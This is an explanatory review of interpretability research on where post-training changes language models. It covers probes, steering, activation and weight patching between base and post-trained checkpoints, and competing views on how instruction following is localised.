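# Where post-training changes language models: truthfulness, confidence and instruction following, layer by layer

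## What post-training is, and how its effects are located inside a model

Post-training turns a language model that continues text into an assistant. It follows pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The network at the end of pretraining is called the base model. Developers then train this model further on example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards, and the result is a post-trained model.

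Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, adds the name George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of dated events and other text typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that model, names Bush in one sentence, gives his dates in office in another, and then stops.

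Both outputs contain the right name, so the model already contained the fact before post-training. Post-training changed something else, and researchers have tried to locate that change in the network by comparing the model before and after. They report that effects on knowledge, truthfulness, confidence or instruction following lie in particular layers, at particular positions in the prompt, or along particular directions of the model's internal state. To judge these reports, readers need a rough idea of how a language model works and what each method of comparison measures.

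### Tokens, layers and internal states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds to it. The internal state at a given position and layer is the vector at that position after that layer. The technical literature calls it the residual stream because it is a running sum that every layer adds to.

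Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block lets each position draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

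This one-way flow is why token positions matter so much in this research. When a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text, as Laubrock points out in *Represented but misread* (2026).

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its internal states are the values it computes with those weights for a particular prompt. Post-training directly changes only the weights, but a changed weight in layer 5 can alter the internal states in that layer and every later one. A difference that shows up in a late layer may therefore originate in a much earlier one, which explains a good part of the disagreement in this field.

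### The stages: SFT, DPO and RL

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common on the web. In SFT, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only its predictions of the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The developers also wrap every message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. These markers stand between the user's text and the answer, so they are an obvious place to look for effects of post-training.

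The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers, on the assumption that

P(answer A preferred to answer B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model, by adjusting the language model's weights on the pairs directly.

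Reinforcement learning (RL) now often means learning from answers that a program can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*. The model responds to mathematics problems, or to instructions with precise constraints, and receives a reward only if the check confirms its answer. Training then makes the tokens that led to rewards more likely. SFT trains a model, token by token, towards one given answer, while the preference and reward stages train it on judgements of whole answers and also make bad ones less likely.

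Recipes vary, and the newest no longer follow this sequence. Lambert describes models from 2026 whose developers start with a general SFT stage, train separate specialists with more SFT and a lot of RL, and then merge the specialists into one final model. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists. The open models that researchers can study stage by stage mostly come from the simpler sequence. Researchers don't yet know how far findings about these models apply to the largest current systems.

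### Models that allow a comparison

To see what post-training changed, researchers need the same model from before and after it. Companies that offer a model only through a paid interface do not normally provide both versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that, with such models, the effect of post-training cannot be separated from other differences between models. A model with public weights may also lack a public base version, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B in *Olmo 3* (2025). Much of the research uses Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which are released as both base and post-trained models.

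Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows only the total effect of post-training. Studying the individual stages requires checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints for Tülu 3 and its OLMo models because, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues, final weights alone do not support many kinds of research. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a more recent release that also includes checkpoints.

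| Model line | Starts from | Released checkpoints after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B, 70B, 405B) | Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RL |
| OLMo 2 7B | its own base model | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct | one shared base model | SFT, DPO, RL in each line |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | the same base model | RL only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | its own base model | SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment stage |
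| Instella-MoE | its own base model | SFT, DPO, RL |

Each checkpoint includes the effects of the earlier training stages. Comparing a DPO checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint before it therefore shows what DPO changed in a model that had already been through SFT, not what DPO would do to a base model. The RL-Zero line of Olmo 3 applies RL directly to the base model, so it shows what RL does without earlier SFT or DPO.

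Both models also need the same prompt. Post-trained models are trained with a chat template and base models are not, so comparing each model in its usual format mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format. Laubrock therefore gave both versions the same plain prompt for the main comparisons and marked the others as confounded.

### Reading a property: probes and class means

The simplest method is the linear probe. A researcher collects inputs with a known property, for example statements that are true or false, runs the model on them and saves the internal state at one layer and one position. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the state h:

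P(true) = σ(w · h + b).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the state, w · h is the sum of each weight times its corresponding number, and b is a constant. The researcher tests the classifier on statements it has not seen and repeats the procedure for every layer. If the classifier predicts well at a layer, the property is decodable there.

Probes need controls because they can predict well for uninteresting reasons. In a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text, Laubrock kept all texts from one source together, in either the training or the test set, so that the probe could not benefit from recognising a topic. Laubrock also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels and compared the probes with classifiers that use only word counts. If word counts work as well, the information was already in the text, and a probe's success is little evidence of what the model has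 computed.

Instead of training a classifier, one can average. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the mean internal state of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and define the direction as

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

They prefer the difference of means to a trained probe because a probe may point the wrong way even when it classifies well. Suppose truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. A logistic-regression probe tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. The difference of means does not tilt like this. A researcher who only wants to classify new examples of the same kind can restore the tilt by correcting for how the data spread around their means.

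Either method can also compare two checkpoints. One can train a probe on the base model and test it on the post-trained model, or compute θ in both and take the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Changing a state: steering and patching

A probe is an outside observer. To find out whether the model's own answer depends on a direction, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the internal state at some layer,

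h′ = h + αθ,

let the remaining layers run on from there, and measure how the output shifts. A common measure is the log-odds of the answer, log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Any large enough push will change something, so a steering result means little without a comparison to random directions of the same length.

Activation patching replaces a state outright. Marks and Tegmark used statements about cities, and the procedure runs as follows.

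1. Run the model on a prompt that says Toronto is in Canada and asks whether this is true. Save the internal state at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, which makes the statement false, and note the log-odds.
3. Run the Chicago prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and one position with the saved state from the Toronto run.
4. Compare the log-odds with those from step 2. If they have moved towards "true", the overwritten state carries something on which the answer depends.
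5. Repeat this for every layer and position.

The result is a map of the sites that matter for this contrast. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) draw and compare such maps for a base model and its post-trained version.

These maps need careful reading because the result can depend on the direction of patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes patching a "clean" state into a corrupted run, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from patching a corrupted state into a clean run, which tests whether the clean state was necessary. If an answer needs components A and B together, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A ruins the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one helps, but corrupting one has no visible effect because the other still produces the answer.

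They also point out that a clean state from a late layer already contains the clean results of all earlier layers, so inserting it at layer 20 can restore the behaviour even if the decisive computation happened at layer 8. A map also covers only the contrast between the chosen prompts. For example, swapping one landmark for another finds components that deal with landmarks but misses those that would respond to a change of language.

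The choice of measure also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences between logits because layers contribute to these by addition, whereas accuracy changes only when a contribution pushes an answer over the threshold. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the measure and the method of corrupting the prompt could change which sites looked important.

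### Exchanging parts between checkpoints

Patching within one model transfers internal states between runs on different prompts. To study post-training, researchers instead transfer them between two checkpoints given the same prompt. They save internal states from a run of one checkpoint, the donor, and insert some of them into a run of the other, the recipient. Du and colleagues do this in both directions between a base model and its post-trained version. If a base-model state works in the post-trained model, this suggests that post-training has kept that representation usable. When a post-trained state fails in the base model, it suggests that the state contains something new, or at least something that the base model's later layers cannot use.

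Laubrock also varies the positions, swapping the states of the text being judged, of the question after it, of the final position, or of the whole prompt. Swapping all positions at one layer has the same effect as stitching, which runs the lower layers of one checkpoint under the upper layers of the other. Moving the boundary between them up and down shows how many post-trained layers are needed for the changed behaviour to appear. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) introduced a related test, which combines the early and late layers of two checkpoints in all four ways to check whether a late change works without the early layers trained with it.

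All such exchanges assume that a given direction represents the same thing in both networks. This assumption is reasonable for checkpoints of one line because they start from the same weights, but it would not hold for two unrelated models. One way to check it is to measure whether a stitched model still predicts ordinary text well.

### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose each internal state had two numbers instead of thousands. At some layer, the states for true statements average (4, 3) and those for false statements average (1, −1). The truth direction is the first average minus the second, θ = (3, 4).

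Suppose a false statement has the state (1.5, 0). A probe built on the class means subtracts their midpoint, (2.5, 1), from the state and takes the dot product of the result with θ. The difference is (−1, −1), so the score is (−1)·3 + (−1)·4 = −7. Because the score is negative, the probe classifies the statement as false. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the state to (1.5, 0) + 0.5·(3, 4) = (3, 2). This raises the score to 0.5·3 + 1·4 = 5.5, so the probe now classifies the statement as true.

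Whether steering flips the answer depends on the model's readout, which is how the model itself turns its state into an answer. Suppose the later layers of model A compute the log-odds of "true" as the first number in the state, plus half the second, minus 2. Steering raises the log-odds from −0.5 to 2, so A switches its answer. Model B has the same states, but its log-odds are four times the first number, minus three times the second, minus 8. Steering leaves them at −2, so B's answer does not change. B also gives the average true statement and the average false statement the same log-odds, −1, so although truth can be decoded from B's states, B does not use it along this direction.

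For patching, suppose a base model's log-odds are 0.5 higher for true statements than for false ones, and that after SFT the gap is 4.5. The base model is the recipient and the SFT checkpoint the donor. With the donor's states at the question positions after layer 16, the base model's gap grows to 3.5. The share of the difference that the patch has transferred is

(patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 75%.

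If the same exchange at the statement positions gives a gap of 0.9, the share is 10%. The question positions then carry most of the change at this layer.

The same formula works within one model, with "corrupt" in place of the recipient and "clean" in place of the donor, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). Shares don't have to add up to 100%, and a single share can fall below 0% or above 100%. A patched gap of 5.3 would give 120%, meaning the hybrid is more extreme than either checkpoint. The formula is also unreliable when the two checkpoints barely differ. If SFT had raised the gap only from 0.5 to 0.6, a random change of 0.1 would have looked like a complete transfer. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how often the patched model ranks the right option first.

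### Comparing weights, and features from both models

It is also possible to compare the weights themselves, without any prompt. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, treats each weight matrix W as one long vector and computes two numbers, which are then averaged within each layer. One is the cosine similarity between the base and the post-trained version. The other is the relative size of the change,

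‖W_post − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of the vector. Post-training typically touches nearly every matrix and changes each of them a little. Applied stage by stage to OLMo 2 1B, this kind of comparison puts almost all of the change in SFT, according to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026).

The size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effect. Wang shuffled the neurons inside one feed-forward block without changing what the block computes, and the cosine similarity fell from about 1 to 0.002. Conversely, a tiny change in the right place could alter behaviour a good deal.

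Crosscoders, introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), can reveal differences between models without a property chosen in advance. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned from the internal states of both models at once. Each feature has one direction for the base model and one for the post-trained model. If the base model's direction shrinks to length zero, the feature counts as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original training method wrongly labels many features as new, because it penalises the length of directions and can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. The paper proposed a version that largely avoids this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*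 (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures.

### Four meanings of "localised"

The claim that an effect of post-training is localised in a layer, position or direction may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Methods that support it |
|---|---|
| The weights changed there | Comparison of weights |
| The property is decodable there | Probes, differences of class means |
| Intervening there controls the behaviour | Steering, patching within one model |
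| Moving that part between checkpoints moves the change | Patching between checkpoints, stitching |

None of these implies the others. Weights in a layer can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour in question. Post-training changes nearly all weights, so a list of changed layers rules out very little. A model may also not use a property that can be decoded from it, as with truth in model B.

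Changing a behaviour by editing one part of a model does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reproduced a well-known result in which editing 16 attention heads (the parallel units of the attention blocks) chosen using probes made a model more truthful. They then searched for the best possible edits at randomly chosen heads, and these often worked just as well. Conversely, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that knowing the layers where patching locates a fact does not help in choosing which layer to edit to change it.

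Exchanging states between checkpoints tests the effect of post-training most directly, because the donor and recipient differ only in that training. However, a donor state from layer 16 carries the effects of all the changed weights below it, so the patch shows whether the change is present at that depth but not which layers produced it. Stitching can narrow that down, though it requires running hybrid models that no one trained.

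Researchers have interpreted such results in three ways. One view is that post-training adds compact parts, such as a small set of internal states or directions that carry a new ability. Another is that it largely preserves what the model represents but changes how the model turns this into an answer. A third is that the changes are spread over many layers that work together, so the effect has no single location.

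## View one: instruction following is added in compact, locatable parts

If post-training adds instruction following as a compact part, that part should work when transplanted from a post-trained model into the base model. Several groups have done this, some with internal states and one with weights. These transplants are the best evidence for the view, but they also show how much of the necessary machinery the base model already has.

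### A vector in place of a written instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, replaced written instructions with vectors. An instruction here is a constraint on the answer, such as a demand for JSON (a structured data format), separate from the question. They ran post-trained models on pairs of prompts, such as a request for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi with and without the demand for JSON. At each layer, they averaged the internal states at the last token of the prompt, separately for prompts with and without the instruction. They then took the difference between the two means and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u for each instruction at that layer.

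To steer a new prompt, they add c·u to the state h at one layer and at every position, with

c = z̄ − h · u,

where z̄ is the average of h · u over prompts that contain the instruction. The steered state then lies as far along the direction as states with the instruction do on average.

The tests used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lower case or without commas. When the prompt left out the format instruction, four post-trained models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2) still met it about 10% of the time by accident. Steering with a single vector raised this to about 30%. Written instructions raised it to between 60% and 90%, so the vector gave less than half the improvement that they did. Adding steering to the written instructions helped noticeably in two of the four models.

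Steering did poorly on an IFEval instruction that asks for an answer ending with a given sentence, probably because averaging over many prompts loses the particular sentence. The vector for avoiding a word made that word more likely, so the researchers computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it. Increasing the strength of a vector for brevity shortened one model's film plot from 324 words to 23, and in a few cases steering produced nonsense or repetition. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes such oversteering as a common problem of methods with fixed settings, and instead adjusts the strength at every step of generation.

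The experiment most relevant to post-training applied vectors from the post-trained Gemma 2 models to the base versions. The vectors improved the base models' compliance, and in the 2B model they worked better than vectors computed from the base model. Post-training had therefore improved something that fits into a single vector. But the base model could already turn that vector into lower-case text or the right format, so the layers that carry out the instruction did not need post-training.

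### Which training stages improve the vector

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built a different kind of vector and followed it through the stages of post-training. They started from the function vector, which Todd and colleagues had introduced for prompts made of worked examples, and extended it to written instructions on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The method has four steps.

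1. Run the model on instructions that it follows correctly, and average the output of each attention head at the last token of the prompt.
2. Put irrelevant text in place of the instruction. Then set one head at a time to its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Pick the 20 heads with the largest effect across tasks and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.
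4. Give the model only the query, for example "Egypt", and add the function vector to the internal state about a third of the way up the network.

In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% without any instruction in the prompt. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy with the vectors rose after SFT and again after DPO, but the last RL stage added little. The tasks need only a short answer to a simple request, so the results don't show whether RL improves the handling of longer or stricter instructions.

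Davidson and colleagues also added the post-trained models' vectors to the corresponding base models. Three base models became almost as accurate as their post-trained versions were with the same vector. The Llama 3.2 base models, which Meta had distilled from larger models, gained nothing or became slightly worse. With that exception, the results agree with the Gemma finding that a base model can carry out a task when given the right vector.

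These vectors come from 20 heads, a small fraction of the hundreds in each model, but that number was fixed in advance to match the earlier work, so it doesn't measure how compact their source is. Individual heads had smaller effects for instructions than for worked examples, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread over more heads. The sets of heads for instructions and worked examples also overlap little, with 7 of 20 in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models.

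Post-training did not affect these overlaps, but it did change where the instruction heads lie. In the base models they were on average several layers deeper than the heads for worked examples, while in the post-trained models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training adds another way of inferring the task and leaves the older one, learning from examples, largely unchanged.

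### The weights behind the vectors

These vectors do not show which weights produce them. To find those weights, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, replaced the weights of one attention head or one feed-forward neuron in the base model with the corresponding weights from an instruction-tuned model, leaving the prompt unchanged.

To measure whether the model's state reflected the instruction after each transplant, they computed the cosine similarity between a steering vector, made by the method of Stolfo and colleagues, and the model's state at a chosen layer and position. A component's score is the share of the gap in similarity between the base and tuned models that transplanting its weights closes.

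The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. Testing every neuron this way takes about 20 days of computing for the 13B model. A shortcut based on gradients takes under half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons include only about half of those the full test finds in the 13B model, and 80% in the 3B model. Sun and colleagues use the shortcut for screening and check the top candidates with real transplants.

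Transplanting weights and transplanting activations pointed to different places. For the instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Further tests separated their roles:

- Disabling a few of the middle heads ruined performance, but giving the base model the tuned versions of those heads restored little of it.
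- Disabling the early neurons also ruined performance, and transplanting them restored much more.
- Neurons in later layers were both necessary and fairly effective when transplanted, and their outputs corresponded more directly to particular output tokens.

Sun and colleagues infer from this that early neurons start the signal that an instruction is present, middle heads collect and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. The middle heads attend much more to the words of the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model. Yet their own weights restore little, so most of this change in attention probably comes from the altered states that reach them from earlier layers.

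The strongest result for the compact view is that restoring only the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following performance in the base models. Components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. But 5% is still a lot of components, including more than 11,000 neurons in the 3B model, and they differ by task. When the researchers transplanted 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction, that instruction usually benefited most.

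These findings also reflect a selection effect. The method needs a steering vector, and only six IFEval tasks produced one strong enough to use. The analysis therefore leaves out instructions whose effect does not fit into one direction, which are the cases most likely to count against a compact mechanism.

Sun and colleagues also tested their scores in practice by using them to merge an instruction model with a coding model, taking each component mainly from the model where it mattered more. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, against 40.3 for a plain average of the weights. But the instruction model alone scored only 35.5, so even plain averaging helped, and the benchmark gain is weaker evidence for localisation than it first appears.

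*Alignment is localized*, a LessWrong post summarizing a small study, makes a bolder claim about the middle layers. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. Copying the tuned model's internal states into the base model shifted it towards the preferred answers, most strongly in a few middle layers, and a small number of directions in those states were enough to produce nearly the whole effect.

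This is weak evidence. It comes from one small model and one dataset, a limitation noted in the post, and it measures preference between finished answers, not whether the model follows instructions. The post also attributes the tuned model to supervised training in one place and to DPO in another, so it is hard to tell which stage produced the effect. Because the study transplants states, not weights, the peak does not show that the middle layers' own weights are responsible.

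### Instruction vectors: patching the end of the instruction

The vectors described so far come mostly from the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied the last token of the instruction, before the model has seen the query, to find out whether a model processes an instruction as soon as it ends or only once there is a query to apply it to.

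The study used the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, each as base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. Its main tasks come in pairs that share the same queries, so only the instruction can account for different answers within a pair. In one pair, the query is an adjective and the task is to give its comparative or its antonym. In another, the query is an animal and the task is to give its typical colour or state whether it can fly. The study also used four tasks from the BigBench benchmark, on metaphors, implied answers, counting and sarcasm, to test whether the results generalise.

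For the patching, the researchers save the model's states at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They then insert the state from one layer into a run where a meaningless filler token replaces the instruction, and measure how far the right answer moves up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these states instruction vectors.

The main measure is the reciprocal rank of the answer token, which is 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. The study also reports the token's logit but gives it less weight because a state with a large norm can raise the logits of all tokens.

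#### Two layers together

Patching two layers at once often helped much more than patching either alone. In the task about flying, for example, layers 3 and 7 made a good pair in the post-trained 1B models, although each did much less separately. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write this as

f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) ≥ f(xᵢ) + f(xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the saved states at two layers and f is the gain from patching them. They call the property superadditivity. If it holds, methods that test one component at a time will undervalue components that work only in combination.

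This is plausible because the query's tokens can attend to the instruction's position at every layer. If only layer 3 is patched, the model must compute that position's later states from the patched one, without the instruction's words in the context, and those states may drift from what they would have been. A second patch at layer 7 corrects them. On this account, the two layers hold successive states of the same summary of the instruction, and the query needs both.

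But the evidence for superadditivity is uneven. In the adjective tasks, a single layer often did as well as the best pair. For antonyms in the 1B SFT model, layer 3 alone raised the reciprocal rank by 0.14, and no pair did better. In the animal tasks, pairs clearly helped and triples helped further. In the 1B SFT model, the best gain for colours rose from 0.11 with two layers to 0.18 with three.

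Reciprocal rank can also produce superadditivity when the layers simply add their contributions to the logit. For example, each layer alone might lift the answer from 100th place to tenth, a gain of 0.09, while both together lift it to first, a gain of 0.99. The study reports the same pattern for logits, which do not have this problem, so the finding does not depend on ranks alone.

The significance test doesn't help establish superadditivity. It records 1 for each sample where the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues report t-statistics of −985 or below. Such values would arise from comparing the average score with 50 instead of 0.5. If the inequality held in half of 100 samples, for example, the t-statistic would be (0.5 − 50) / 0.05025 ≈ −985. A test like this is significant whatever the data are. For layers 3 and 7 in the task about flying, the SFT model's value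 of −1,012 would mean that the inequality held in either 39 or 62 of the 100 samples. The case for superadditivity therefore rests on the average gains, which support it for some tasks.

#### Base models form these vectors too

To test whether the states encode the task, the researchers wrote 200 paraphrases of each instruction with a language model's help and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the state. The probe was right more than 98% of the time in both base and post-trained models, so the states already encoded the task before post-training.

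The patching results say something similar. The table gives the largest gain that patching one or two layers achieved for each task and checkpoint.

| Task and model | Gain in reciprocal rank (base / SFT / DPO) | Gain in logit (base / SFT / DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, 1B | 0.16 / 0.14 / 0.13 | −5.42 / 1.73 / 2.24 |
| Comparative, 1B | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.07 | −5.94 / 1.46 / 2.11 |
| Colour, 1B | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 1.15 / 3.15 / 3.04 |
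| Can fly, 1B | 0.17 / 0.05 / 0.04 | −0.40 / 4.18 / 3.73 |
| Antonym, 7B | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.10 | −2.30 / −0.84 / 0.87 |
| Comparative, 7B | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.12 | −3.00 / −1.75 / −0.12 |
| Colour, 7B | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.43 / 0.75 / 1.91 |
| Can fly, 7B | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.66 / 4.11 / 5.36 |

Measured by rank, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues prefer, instruction vectors help the base models about as much as the post-trained ones, and considerably more in the 1B task about flying. Measured by logit, the post-trained models gain more in all eight rows. But among the 1B models, the base model has the largest logit gains on all four BigBench tasks. It is hard to see a clear effect of post-training in these numbers.

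The gains are also modest. An average gain of 0.16 is equivalent to the patch moving the answer from far down the list to first place in about one prompt in six and doing nothing in the rest. One or two layers at a single position evidently carry some of the instruction, but patching them does not restore normal performance.

The best layers are in similar places in the SFT and DPO models but elsewhere in the base model. For antonyms in the 1B models, the best combinations tend to include layer 1 in the base model and layer 3 after post-training. The effective layers are also more spread out in the post-trained models. The study's interpretation is that post-training refines instruction vectors without changing their nature.

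### Do instruction vectors select later circuits?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and propose that instruction vectors act as circuit selectors. On this account, the model builds the vector in its early layers, using much the same components for every task, and the vector then determines which components in later layers process the query. They also claim that base models can already build the vectors, and that instruction tuning adds the vectors' ability to select circuits.

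Because ordinary patching tests components one at a time, they developed a method that traces paths through the network without changing anything. A feed-forward block is not linear, since each neuron responds or stays silent depending on the input. For one given input, though, the pattern of responses is known, and the block then does the same as a matrix,

W₂ D W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ are the block's weights and D is a diagonal matrix that records how each neuron responds to this input (for the simplest type of neuron, 1 if active and 0 if not). The same trick works for the normalisation steps. With the attention weights also held at their observed values, the whole computation becomes a sum over paths, each leading from one input token through a series of heads and blocks to the output.

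There are too many paths to examine them all, so the method follows each head only to the position it attends to most, or to the top two or three in smaller runs. A path counts as high-ranking if its contribution alone would put the right answer among the top 100 tokens. The researchers then counted which input tokens these paths start from and which attention heads they pass through.

The last token of the instruction was usually the source of the most high-ranking paths. The exception was the instruction about flying, which sets the task in its first sentence and asks for yes or no in its second. Most of its paths started from the full stop after the first sentence, where the task was already complete. This fits the idea that models process an instruction as early as possible.

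At that token, the paths for different tasks ran through nearly the same heads in the lowest layers and through different heads in higher layers. This is the evidence for circuit selection, but it does not fully support the claim.

The criterion for a high-ranking path depends on the correct answer. For the adjective "big", the answer is "bigger" under one instruction and "small" under the other. The late-layer heads that promote "bigger" may well differ from those that promote "small", whether or not an instruction vector determines which heads are used. Path tracing also doesn't intervene on the model. A direct test would swap the instruction vectors of two tasks and check whether the later heads switch too.

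The study also lacks a comparison with base models. It describes the pattern of similar early heads and different late heads in general terms rather than as unique to the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Without that comparison, it cannot show that instruction tuning makes selection possible. Memory limits confined the path analysis to the 1B models, and mostly to the two adjective tasks. All instructions were short and separate from the query, whereas real prompts often mix the two and may have no single token at which the instruction ends.

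### One direction for compliance, or many?

A compact mechanism could also be a general signal that the model is complying with its instructions, whatever they are. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for such a signal by training linear probes on models' internal states to predict whether an answer would satisfy its instruction. They found a direction that predicts this even at the first token of the answer.

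On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes scored an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.88, but on new types of instruction they fell close to chance. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so chance is 0.5. Steering along the direction improved compliance slightly. The direction was also more closely tied to a prompt's phrasing than one would expect of a general representation of compliance. Later papers call it the "instruction-following dimension", but that name is too broad for a direction that predicts success mainly within known kinds of instruction.

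Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested the idea of a general signal more broadly. They used nine tasks, from hitting an exact number of characters to writing in a formal register, and three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B). They trained one probe per task and one general probe on all the tasks. Averaged over the nine tasks, the specialised probes reached an accuracy of 76% for Llama, 75% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 72%, 68% and 63% for the general probe. However, the general probe did better than the specialised probe for writing on a topic.

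Two further results from Rocchetti and Ferrara count more heavily against a single mechanism. Probes trained on one task transferred well only to some others, and erasing the information the general probe relied on barely hurt most of the specialised probes. The tasks also differed in depth. Probes could detect in the first few layers whether an answer met a length limit or a request for JSON, but tone and topic became clear only in later layers.

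They also report that the probes perform at chance on the chat-template tokens before the answer and improve only once the answer begins. They conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing and do not plan it in advance. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, but the difference may arise because some of the correct and incorrect answers came from existing datasets, not from the model under study. A model's state before the answer cannot indicate whether text it did not write will follow the instruction, so chance performance at that point is poor evidence that models do not plan their own answers.

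*SAIF* (2025) breaks instruction representations down into many sparse features, arguing that a single direction is too coarse for something as complicated as an instruction. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracks how instructions, such as an instruction to lie, rotate a model's internal states from layer to layer. The pattern is noisier in models that don't reliably follow instructions, such as Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the lying task. If the relevant direction changes between layers, a direction found in one layer may not represent the same thing in another.

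These findings and the limited overlap between tasks in Sun and colleagues' transplants favour a modest version of the compact view. Models seem to follow individual instructions using parts that can be located, and to process different instructions in similar stages, but there is little sign of one component for following instructions in general.

### Does post-training improve the forming of the vector or its use?

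The studies disagree about whether post-training improves how models form instruction vectors or how they use them. According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, base models form good instruction vectors but cannot use them. The steering experiments suggest that base models can use a good vector but have trouble producing one, since they follow instructions much better when they receive a vector from a post-trained model.

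The results may conflict partly because the studies take their vectors from different places. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take theirs from the end of the instruction, while Stolfo and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues take theirs from the end of the prompt, after the query. Attention heads have to carry the instruction from the first point to the second, where the answer begins. If a base model encodes the instruction but carries too little of it forward, it would pass the probe at the end of the instruction, do poorly on its own, and improve when someone inserts the missing vector further along. That would explain both sets of results.

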